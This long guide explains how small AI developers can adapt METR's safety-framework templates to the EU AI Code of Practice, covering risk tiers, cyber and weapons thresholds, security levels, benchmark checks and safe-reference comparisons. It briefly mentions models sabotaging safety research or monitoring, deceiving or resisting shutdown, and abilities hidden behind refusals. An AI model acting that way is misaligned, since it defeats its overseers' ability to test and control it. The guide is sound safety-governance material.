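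This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to sign the template unchanged, because Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework. The key quotes the Code's definition of state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, and best practice means whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available method. A small company can't realistically exceed its largest competitors on every point. But most duties in the Code depend on what is appropriate for the risk, and a company may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk that way. Measure 10.1 also requires companies to record why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so a short note beside each important clause would help.

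A developer who copies from METR's comparison of the August and November editions could end up with superseded wording, because the comparison contains both texts. An older edition may also have the wrong scope. In a footnote to the first edition, METR limited the framework to models that could rival leading models from the top five to fifteen AI companies. A developer well behind those companies might conclude that its Framework covered none of its models, even though the AI Act applied to one of them. METR has written a simpler template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers in that position.

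### Clauses to copy, complete or decide

Most of the template's clauses fall into one of three groups.

| What the developer does | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Copies the wording | Definitions of the four required risks; sources to consult when looking for others; events that require a new full assessment; annual review and changelog |
| Fills in a fact | People responsible; models covered; any outside influence on releases; contact points for incident reports; version number and date |
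| Makes a decision | Trigger points; risks beyond the required four; risk tiers and safety margins; safeguards at each tier; Security Goal; forecasts |

Copying is safest where METR stayed close to the Code. For example, it took its definitions of the four required risks almost word for word from the Code's appendix, and a company would gain nothing by rewriting them.

Some routine text needs editing. In the November edition's summary, the hypothetical developer promises to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, leaving out the Code's condition that publication be necessary. The August edition kept that condition, and a developer that wants to publish only when it must would need to restore it.

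Trigger points need some thought, even though they look like a standard clause. In the November edition, the developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles, after each stage of post-training, before giving more teams access, and before connecting the model to new tools. Effective compute is the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in training methods. METR leaves a blank where the company must justify its choice.

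Take the model from the previous section that needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and suppose that its training methods do not change during the run. If the company first tests at 10^23 FLOP and then at every doubling, it will run seven tests:

1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The next doubling would be at 1.28 × 10^25, after the main run has finished, so nearly half of the training would happen after the last of these tests. That is almost six weeks on 4,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, and the model is at its most capable during that time. The company could add a test every two weeks, since the Code allows triggers based on time. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations, so the extra cost should be modest.

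Developers should be especially careful with marginal-risk clauses, which they may find in other companies' frameworks. Such a clause lets a company change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models, on the reasoning that one company's restraint achieves little once others have made the same danger widely available. The AI Office discussed these clauses in July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a body it chairs for companies that have signed the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the Office attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. A small developer will nearly always have competitors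 with stronger models, so a loosely worded clause could excuse almost any release, and the simplest course is to leave it out.

### Choosing a cyber tier

Defining the tiers requires the most judgement from a developer. Under Measure 4.1, each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must use tiers for the four required risks, which are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. For other risks, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

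METR's August 2025 edition sets its cyber tier at the point where a model could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. In measurable terms, a model reaches the tier if, when testers draw out its best performance, it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The first edition only described the tier, comparing the attacks to those of nation states, so two teams of testers could easily have disagreed about whether a model had reached it.

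To apply the measure, a company needs a set of challenges and a record of how long experts took to solve each one. Hacking competitions are one source. The company runs the model several times on each challenge and fits a curve to the results, because success usually becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k),

where t is the time an expert needs, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly its success falls off. When t equals H, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of k. The model reaches METR's tier when H is eight hours.

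Suppose that testing gives H = 4 hours and k = 1. The model is well below the tier, but its chance of success on an eight-hour task is still 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one in three. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. Still, a model well below a 50% tier can already be useful to an attacker who keeps trying.

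The Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working. A company could treat the tier as reached when H is four hours, which is one doubling early. If its best estimate for a new model were three hours, with a plausible range of two to five, the upper end of the range would exceed four hours, and the company would need either more testing or the safeguards.

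In the August edition, METR lists these safeguards for the cyber tier:

- before developing a model that reaches the tier, security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights
- before releasing it, identity checks on customers who want its advanced hacking abilities
- automated and manual monitoring to detect criminals, with bans and possible referral to the police
- training the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters on what goes in and comes out

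A company has to put the security in place before it develops the model, so it has to budget for that security using a rough estimate of how capable the model will be. If it waits until it can test the model, it will already have broken its own rule.

The other safeguards assume that customers reach the model through the company's servers. Many small developers publish their weights instead, so they cannot check who is using the model, monitor its use or enforce filters. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing. Such a developer should replace these safeguards with commitments it can keep, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or keeping the weights private if a model reaches the tier. METR includes a ban on open release in its August tier for chemical and biological weapons but not in its cyber tier.

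METR also warns that its example safeguards may be insufficient and that the Code does not prescribe METR's tiers. The first edition gave a fuller list of weaknesses: many hacking questions have legitimate uses, criminals can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and monitoring may catch them only after they have done damage. A developer can adapt this list for its own Framework and will need something similar in the Model Report, which has to describe the limits of the developer's safety mitigations.

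### When a model has already passed the tier

Eight hours was a reasonable choice in August 2025. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, using mostly software tasks and covering more than hacking. GPT-5, released that month, scored under four hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These figures do not directly test the cyber tier, but they strongly suggest that leading models have passed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in OpenAI's framework.

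If a company's model has already reached the only cyber tier in its Framework, the Framework breaks the Code's rule that at least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached. The rule matters because once a model has reached every tier, no test result can trigger new safeguards or delay a release, and the company has nothing left to forecast. METR makes the same point about weapons in a drafting note to the August edition, which says that a company whose models have reached the first tier needs a second.

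The tier a small developer can use depends on the abilities of its own model. A developer whose model is about as capable as GPT-5 could probably still use the eight-hour tier, although its next model might well exceed that tier. A developer that has fine-tuned or distilled a much stronger model should test the result before assuming that the tier applies.

Raising the number may not work, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A company that chose a 32-hour tier could have trouble showing that the tier was measurable. A better next tier might involve a complete attack. For example, the company could build a simulated office network with no known flaws and count the tier as reached if the model takes control of the network without help in any of ten attempts. This test is harder to set up than a list of challenges, and a small company would probably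 need an outside tester to do it well.

The August edition's other tiers need similar checks. A model reaches METR's loss-of-control tier if it has the same 50% success rate on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. METR also adds a sabotage tier for models that can undermine safety research or monitoring inside the company, but gives no test score for it, so a developer would have to find one.

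For weapons, METR presumes that a model reaches the tier if it matches Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on biology tests, because the developers of those models had applied extra safeguards as a precaution. This is easy to check, but all three models date from 2025, and a small developer's new model could match them. METR also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this tier, arguing that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that nuclear weapons require materials a model cannot supply. The risk that the Code requires companies to address includes both, so a company that copies the exclusion should also copy the reasons and be ready to defend them.

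METR's August edition leaves the manipulation tier blank, so a developer using it has to write its own. One approach is to have people discuss a political question with either the model or a trained human persuader and measure how far their opinions move. The developer could then set the tier at some multiple of the human result. It should run the experiment before choosing the multiple, since the model may already exceed one that seems reasonable on paper.

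### Security

The Framework must also cover how the company protects the model itself. Under Commitment 6, the company sets a Security Goal that defines which attackers it aims to keep out. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal should reflect the model's current and expected capabilities, because a more dangerous model is a more attractive target for theft.

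METR expresses its requirements using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute. SL1 should keep out amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal organisations and insiders, and SL5 should withstand the best-resourced states. The Code doesn't require any RAND level, and Samwald and colleagues mention the report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with. SL3 fits the attackers that every Security Goal must cover, but a company that writes "SL3" in its Framework promises to meet RAND's full description of that level, which may differ from the Code's list of measures.

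In the first edition, METR required security at SL4 or higher for models that could substantially automate AI research, while admitting that nobody had yet developed such measures. In August it lowered the requirement to SL3 or higher. A company that had adopted the earlier wording would have had to stop work once its models could automate research to that degree, or break its Framework.

The Code's list of measures is long. A rough selection shows the range:

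| Area | Examples of what the Code lists |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, strong access controls, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, encryption in storage and transit, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Access through software | Checks at least every six months on who and what can reach the weights, limits on output rate |
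| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, outside reviews where the company lacks expertise, tools to detect intruders, a team to respond to alerts |

Many small companies already do most of what the first row lists. The last row is harder for a company of forty people, which may struggle to find staff to watch for alerts at night. It could buy monitoring from a specialist firm. If it rents its computers, as it probably will, the cloud provider controls who enters the data centre, so the Framework should refer to the contract instead of promising inspections the company cannot carry out.

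The Code allows a company to replace a listed measure that does not suit its organisation or systems with another that achieves the same objective, provided that it explains the substitution in the Model Report. The company can also introduce measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. It doesn't need its strongest protections at the start of training, when the model's weights are still close to random.

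METR's November edition includes the exemption from Commitment 6 for models less capable than a downloadable one, but this exemption may be hard to apply. The Code uses the word "inferior", which could cause disputes if the company's model is weaker overall but better at a specific task such as finding software flaws. A careful developer would name the stronger downloadable model and compare the two on each of the four required risks. The AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model, so an exempt company still needs reasonable protection.

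A company that plans to publish its model's weights must still protect them during training and testing, because a theft would put the model into circulation before testing was finished.

### Forecasting the next tier

The estimate of when a company will reach its next tier is the item small developers are least likely to have written before. The Code lets the company give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but requires it to state its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

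A company with several models can base its forecast on its own results. Suppose its last model could complete two-hour hacking tasks half the time, and the one before, eight months earlier, could do the same with one-hour tasks. The eight-hour tier is two more doublings away, which would take 16 months at the same pace or eight months at twice the pace. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, so the company should give the forecast as a range and explain why progress could speed up.

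Companies may also use surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made together with other providers. Small developers have a lot to gain from this because it avoids the cost of a forecasting team. The Signatory Taskforce would be a convenient place to share the work because it includes the AI Office, and the European Commission describes its purpose as coherent application of the Code. Shared estimates would also make it harder for one company to justify choosing a distant date for its own convenience.

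A developer still has to adjust an industry-wide forecast for its own models. If outside forecasters expect leading models to pass a tier between January and July 2027, and the developer's models have usually been nine to twelve months behind, its own range is October 2027 to July 2028. It should then check this range against its training schedule. If its next large run finishes in September 2028, it may not have a model at that tier before then, unless it gets there sooner by fine-tuning a stronger open model or giving its existing model better tools. Because the template requires SL3 security before development, a company using it would have to plan the security work around the start of that run, months before the forecast date.

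## A framework for developers behind the frontier

METR's full template requires a company to set risk tiers, choose safeguards and forecast dates for abilities that its models may be years from having. METR's shorter draft, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, lets developers well behind the leading laboratories put off most of this work. Under its Pre-Frontier Measures, a developer runs a few cheap benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. As soon as a model scores too well on any of them, the Frontier Measures apply. The developer must then test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and stop if it lacks the matching safeguards.

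Leading companies also work in steps. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says that frameworks typically use two types of threshold in sequence. METR's draft adapts this idea to a smaller budget. METR calls the draft illustrative and does not recommend it, so a company that adopts it has to be able to defend the details.

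### The benchmark checks

A developer can stay under the Pre-Frontier Measures as long as its models score below every figure in the General Capability Threshold and the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

The General Capability Threshold measures overall ability. METR's example benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). METR leaves the threshold scores blank but wants them set conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. Most of the models it lists for reference came out later that year, so a developer that copied their scores would set its thresholds too high.

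The Pre-Hazard Thresholds cover weapons, cyber offence and AI research. For weapons, METR suggests two tests of laboratory knowledge, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, on which human experts score 79% and 38.4%. For AI research it suggests LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems that records when each problem came out. For cyber offence it suggests eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws in real software. The eyeballvul score, called F1, combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

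F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that a program has 60 flaws and a model reports 100, of which 10 are real. Its precision is 10%, its recall is about 17%, and its F1 is 12.5%. The best reference score in METR's draft is only slightly higher, at 14.1%. If a developer filled in this blank with a round number such as 30%, no model of early 2024 would have come near the threshold.

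The condition on biological data does not depend on a test score. A model trained on genetic sequences could do badly at exam questions and still help someone design a pathogen. METR warns that such models may need tests and safeguards beyond those in the draft. The draft's introduction mentions chemical and biological data, but its later instructions mention only biological data. A developer should use the broader version and state how much of this data it would count as special training.

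The company names a person or team to run the checks and publishes the scores with each release. Every three to six months, it gives an outside auditor the scores and an estimate of when its models will reach a threshold. METR expects the estimate to come from scaling laws, curves that show how scores have risen with training compute. A committee must approve any change to the thresholds at least two weeks before it takes effect. This prevents a company from raising a threshold on the day a model crosses it, but a company with a good forecast could still raise it a month earlier.

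### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

When a model reaches a threshold, the responsible team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company, and the Frontier Measures apply immediately. The company must then carry out what METR calls the capability evaluation process.

The testers start by looking for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do easily. If the model can't do them, it very probably lacks the ability. But the testers have to try as hard to get the model to succeed as an attacker who had stolen it would. They may need to retrain it to stop refusing, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together.

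The company writes a report containing the results and a pre-scaleup safety case, an argument about how much more training it can do before the model might reach a dangerous level of ability without the necessary safeguards. A company committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide which abilities the evidence rules out.

The company repeats the process for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model it evaluated. The comparison is always with the last evaluated model, so a company can't avoid the rule by doubling its compute twice. The company also repeats the process at least every six months, because better prompts and tools can improve a model without new training.

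There are three kinds of halt:

- The company stops training at the limit set by the approved safety case.
- It does not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's abilities.
- If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it stops further frontier development until it can.

The safeguards vary a lot between risks. For weapons, the company needs enough security to stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing the model, and its refusals or filters must keep the model from meaningfully helping attackers. For automated AI research, it needs security against state hackers' top-priority operations, which a small company has little hope of achieving, so reaching that threshold would in practice mean stopping. For cyber offence, METR only requires the company to study the danger and consider safeguards, which is too weak for a risk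 that has grown so quickly. METR cautions that this half of the draft may be inadequate for the most advanced developers. A company whose model crosses a threshold would do better to move to the full template.

### An example

Fernhill, an invented developer, has forty staff and a model trained on 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It fills in the template's blanks with figures well below METR's reference scores and tests the model. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming, and tests it again.

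| Benchmark | Reference score | Fernhill's threshold | First test | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 76% | 77% |
| SimpleQA | 39.0% (GPT-4o) | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| MATH | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 65% | 58% | 63% |
| HumanEval | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 45% | 38% | 39% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% (GPT-4o) | 12% | 8% | 8% |
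| eyeballvul | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 35% | 24% | 38% |

In the first test, every score is below its threshold. Fernhill has no special biological training data, so it can release the model, publish the scores and carry on. After reinforcement learning, the MATH score of 63% is still just below its threshold, but the LiveCodeBench score has risen to 38%, which is high enough on its own for the Frontier Measures to apply.

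Fernhill must now run the capability evaluation process, but it doesn't have to test every risk equally thoroughly. METR asks developers to evaluate an ability unless they already have strong reason to think the model lacks it. Fernhill's biology scores have barely changed, so a few simple laboratory tasks may be enough for that risk, and it can spend most of its money on the hacking and AI research tests. If its next model uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the same training methods, it will have four times the effective compute and need a new evaluation. It will also be above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

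The example also shows two weak points in the procedure. First, a scaling law based on the main training run would probably have missed the jump in programming, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little extra compute. Fernhill should therefore run the benchmarks after each stage of training. Second, METR's rule uses the raw score, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the model's true level could easily be above the 80% threshold. A more careful developer would compare the upper end of that range with the threshold.

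### Why the 2024 scores no longer work

Fernhill's first set of scores would be unusually low for a model built in 2026. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models that it had made by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. It published these results, with GPT-4o's for comparison:

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
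|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 94.5% | 57.5% |

All six models beat GPT-4o on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and five beat it at programming. If a developer had set its thresholds at GPT-4o's level, all six would have exceeded at least one of them, including a model small enough to run on a phone. By the rule of thumb for training compute, even the largest model used less than 10^25 FLOP, so a model can exceed these thresholds without triggering any EU duty to write a Framework.

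These results are well over a year old, and developers can now start from stronger open models, so the share that would fail today is probably higher. Thresholds at early-2024 levels would therefore trigger the Frontier Measures from the first day for most new general-purpose language models. The less demanding stage would remain useful mainly for specialised or very small models.

A high score on one benchmark does not make a model dangerous. The smallest DeepSeek model beats GPT-4o at mathematics but scores only about half as high at programming, and nobody would expect it to run a cyberattack. Once small models can all score well on a benchmark, it no longer helps developers tell harmless models from worrying ones. MMLU and HumanEval were close to this point in 2024, when the reference models scored between 85% and 92%.

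Benchmark questions also leak. People post them online, developers collect the pages as training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. This error is fairly safe in a developer's own model, because an inflated score leads to more testing. It is more dangerous in the reference model, because a threshold based on its inflated score would be too high. A new model that wasn't trained on the questions could then be just as capable but score below the threshold and be judged harmless.

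LiveCodeBench lets a developer choose problems published after it collected its training data, which reduces the risk that the model trained on them. But scores from different periods aren't directly comparable. In METR's draft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 48.8% on problems from April to June 2024. DeepSeek reported 38.9% for a later version of the same model on problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Only the older version would exceed a threshold of 45%, so the developer has to specify the dates of the problems along with the score.

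Poor testing is the most serious weakness, because it makes a capable model look harmless. METR explains that a model's refusals can hide an ability, and that fine-tuning, better prompts or tools can bring it out later. The scoring method also affects the result. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right about 68% of the time. METR's draft mentions such methods "where appropriate" and gives detailed instructions only for agent benchmarks, in which the model uses tools over many steps.

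Developers that publish their weights have a harder problem, because other people can keep improving the model after release. DeepSeek's six models show how much difference this can make, since DeepSeek built them from models that other companies had published. A developer of an open model should add reasoning training to a copy and test that copy, even if it plans to release the version without it. Otherwise it will have tested a weaker model than outsiders could soon make from the one it releases.

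### A fixed date or a fixed level of danger

METR ties its General Capability Threshold to the models of early 2024. People have used those models widely without a catastrophe, so a weaker model is unlikely to cause one. A fixed date is also hard for a company to manipulate. But as the field improves, a growing number of harmless models will exceed the threshold, and each will need expensive tests. A small company facing that expense would be tempted to raise the thresholds or drop the policy.

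A developer could instead use a moving reference, such as the best models of twelve months earlier. This would keep the benchmark-only stage available, but the permitted level of ability would rise with the frontier even after leading models had become dangerous. Leading models had probably passed METR's eight-hour cyber tier by May 2026. In May 2027, a twelve-month rule would let a small developer release a model slightly less capable than those after running only benchmark checks.

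A fixed level of danger is the better choice, because a cyberattack does not become less harmful with time. The developer would set each threshold below the scores of models that competent testers have found unable to do the dangerous task. It would raise the threshold only when testers found that stronger models could not do the task either. Fernhill could raise its MATH threshold on this basis, since many harmless models now score above 65%. It should keep its ProtocolQA threshold where it is until it has evidence about weapons.

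This approach depends on other people's tests being public and thorough, and a small developer can't easily check them. The danger from some capabilities may also change. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm once software companies have used similar models to fix their products. That is a reason to review the thresholds every year, but only evidence about the harm should change them.

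### How four smaller developers decide when to test

Magic, G42, Cohere and Naver published shorter policies than the largest laboratories did. They use quite different rules for when serious testing begins.

| Developer | What starts fuller testing | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | A full system of dangerous-capability tests before substantial further development or public release |
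| G42 | Benchmark results that do not rule out a dangerous ability | In-depth tests of that ability |
| Naver | Three months since the last evaluation, or a sixfold rise in performance | A new evaluation for loss of control |
| Cohere | No benchmark trigger | Safety and security testing throughout development |

Magic's rule is the closest to METR's draft. If the dangerous-capability tests are not ready when a model crosses the threshold, Magic promises to halt development until they are. Its engineers must also tell the board. A single programming benchmark makes sense for a company that builds coding models, though it would reveal little about biology. The threshold is now easy to reach. Three of DeepSeek's six models scored above 50% in January 2025, including one with 14 billion parameters. Magic can raise the threshold, with the board's approval and advice from outside experts, if public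 evidence shows that stronger models can spread without significant catastrophic risk. This condition is close to the fixed level of danger described above.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, says it developed its framework with METR and the non-profit SaferAI. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. When evaluators clear a stronger model, the standard rises without a change to the framework's text. The presumption depends on the quality of both the outside evaluation and G42's own testing. METR quotes G42's promise to use fine-tuning and tools to bring out a model's abilities, and its plan to test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. A developer that works mainly in one language should also test in that language,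 because an English benchmark could badly understate what its model can do.

G42 also promises to add a higher threshold once a model reaches an existing one. A small developer could use this clause in an EU Framework, which must always have a tier that the model has not reached.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, uses elapsed time and performance growth, rather than a score, to decide when to test its models. It aims to test for loss of control every three months, twice as often as METR's draft requires. But if a model's performance rises fivefold just after an evaluation, Naver can wait until the next quarterly one, while METR's rule would require a new evaluation after a fourfold rise in effective compute. The measures differ, though Naver treats computing power as a possible indicator of performance. Under its policy, Naver should deploy a system only if the safeguards have proven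 effective, and it may have to withhold some special-purpose systems. But METR finds no capability threshold in the policy, so a developer that copied it would still have to decide which test results call for which safeguards.

Cohere (2025), a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, starts from how customers use its products. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* rates the likelihood and severity of harms such as discriminatory summaries of job applications, insecure code and malware. It rates malware as unlikely because employers normally control what staff may do with company tools. Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. The approach works only while the developer knows who the users are, and customers who run Cohere's models on their own computers must do their own monitoring. A company that publishes its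 weights could not use this reasoning, and METR counts no capability thresholds in this framework either.

It is harder to tell whether the companies still apply these policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all four in December 2025, with no revision date for any of them. G42's framework page was still online in May 2026, and Cohere's launch announcement was still online in June 2026. Neither company appears to have withdrawn its policy, but a web page is weak evidence that a company follows its policy. G42 promised annual external reviews and a transparency report, which would be much better evidence.

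Magic's position is the most doubtful. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), an article on the developer site Hugging Face, describes a company that had 24 employees in August 2024, raised about half a billion dollars and "then went silent". Magic may still follow its policy in private, but outsiders have no recent model or test result to check it against. The December list shows that Naver's policy was public, but not whether the quarterly evaluations take place.

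### Which legal duties the draft covers

The draft is normally a voluntary policy if the model is below the EU's compute threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold needs more than the draft, even if the model's scores are very low.

The framework's benchmark checks could serve as the quick tests that the Code requires at trigger points. But Measure 1.2, as METR quotes it, also requires a full assessment of systemic risk at least before the model goes on the market, and the Pre-Frontier Measures contain no such assessment. A weak model may qualify for lighter treatment under the Code's rule on similarly safe models, but only if the developer meets that rule's conditions, which do not include a low MMLU score.

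The draft also has no threshold for manipulation, and its weapons threshold covers chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. Its threshold for automated AI research covers only part of what the Code means by loss of control, which also includes deception and resistance to shutdown. The Pre-Frontier Measures set no security requirements, although the Code requires protection throughout a model's life unless the model is exempt. A developer would also have to add the parts of the full template from METR (2025) on monitoring after release, serious incidents and record keeping.

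Some of the work is still reusable. A company that has run the checks for a year has test results for its Model Report, a record of how its scores rise with compute, and a person who knows how to run the tests. The record would be especially useful for the Framework's forecast of when a model will reach the next tier.

METR's draft could help small frontier developers meet a duty to employees under California's SB 53, but it would not replace the short transparency report they have to publish. The law prohibits frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires them to give those employees clear notice of their rights. The draft has a procedure for employees to report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, but it does not explain these legal rights, so a small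 developer would need to add that notice. Only large frontier developers have to provide an anonymous channel, and they would also need a much fuller framework than this draft.

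## Using comparison with an existing model to shorten the work

A developer of any size can skip some of the Code's most demanding duties for a model above the EU's compute threshold by showing that the model poses no more risk than an existing one. Under the Code, the existing model is a "safe reference model" and the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer makes a separate comparison for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

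More developers may soon need this comparison. When the Code came out, its drafters said they had written the safety rules for only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a fast way to contest it. The threshold has not changed since.

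### Choosing a reference model

Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the EU market before the Code's publication. Otherwise, it must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
2. The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safety mitigations.
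3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, so a model from June 2025 can qualify even if nobody has assessed it for all four required risks. A model from August 2025 needs the full assessment.

The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. It makes the same assumption for another company's model if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. This rules out most commercial competitors' models, which a developer can use but not inspect. The realistic candidates for comparison are the developer's own earlier models and older open-weight models, which anyone can download.

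It is unclear whether the reference model must pose systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues' glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which suggests that it must. But they define "similar model" to include models with or without systemic risk, and give safe reference models as an example. A developer can avoid this question by choosing a reference model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but probably few open-weight models from before July 2025 qualify.

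Those models will also become less useful with time. A model trained in 2027 with current methods will probably beat one from early 2025 on at least some tests, even if it is far behind the frontier. In the long run, the rule may be most useful to a company that has already fully assessed one model and can use it as the reference for a smaller or cheaper successor.

### Comparing the new model with the reference

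Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the new model:

- After identifying the model's risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

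Benchmark scores alone cannot show that a new model poses no more risk than the reference model. Suppose the reference model only answers questions, while the new one can operate a computer for hours without supervision. The two might score the same on a cybersecurity quiz, but the new model could carry out an attack that the older one could only describe.

The comparison is between one version of each model. If a company offers a basic version and one with more tools, the basic version's status does not carry over to the other.

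The condition on scores is strict because it covers every relevant benchmark. If two models are equally capable, either could score slightly higher on a given test. With ten independent tests, the chance that the new model scores lower on all of them is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The allowance for a negligible error helps, and developers may also disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk. But a developer is still more likely to pass if it runs fewer tests, so it should choose its benchmarks before it sees any scores and record the choice in its Framework.

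Developers must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. This is compatible with the allowance for negligible error if developers can ignore a small difference only when their tests are precise enough to show that it really is small. Otherwise, a company could pass by running a test with too few questions to detect a difference.

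The benchmarks must also meet Measure 3.2, which sets the standard for full evaluations, so a developer can't simply reuse scores from the quick checks it ran at trigger points during training.

### What the status removes

| Duty | Where it appears | What must be similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Give independent external evaluators free access after release | Measure 3.5 | The model, for the risk in question |
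| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Appendix 3.5 | The model, for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Measure 7.6 | The model, for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report | Measure 10.2 | The model, presumably for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Framework | Measure 10.2 | All of the company's models |

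Measure 10.2 does not specify whether a model needs the status for every risk before its developer can leave out the public summary. The November 2025 edition of METR's template reduces publication only for the risks where the developer has established similarity. This is sensible for a company that has the status for only some risks.

For most small developers, the exemption from external testing will save the most work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the Code does not define "appropriate" access and that giving outsiders more access could strain a company's internal capacity. The paper also argues that wider access makes external tests more rigorous, so that evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability and governments and customers trust the results more. A company that uses the exemption loses this second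 check, so it might still pay for an external test of the risk it understands least.

The company still has to write a Framework, identify the risks of each new model, apply safety mitigations and report serious incidents by the usual deadlines. It also has to write a Model Report, with an extra passage explaining why both models meet the conditions in Appendix 2. If something undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the company must update the report without waiting for a six-month deadline.

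Monitoring after release also continues, because the exemption in Measure 3.5 covers only free access for external evaluators. Both editions of METR's template go further, allowing the developer to reduce "post-market monitoring" and "simplify reporting". A developer that copies these phrases should limit them to the exemptions in the table.

### Whether a company can do less testing of its own

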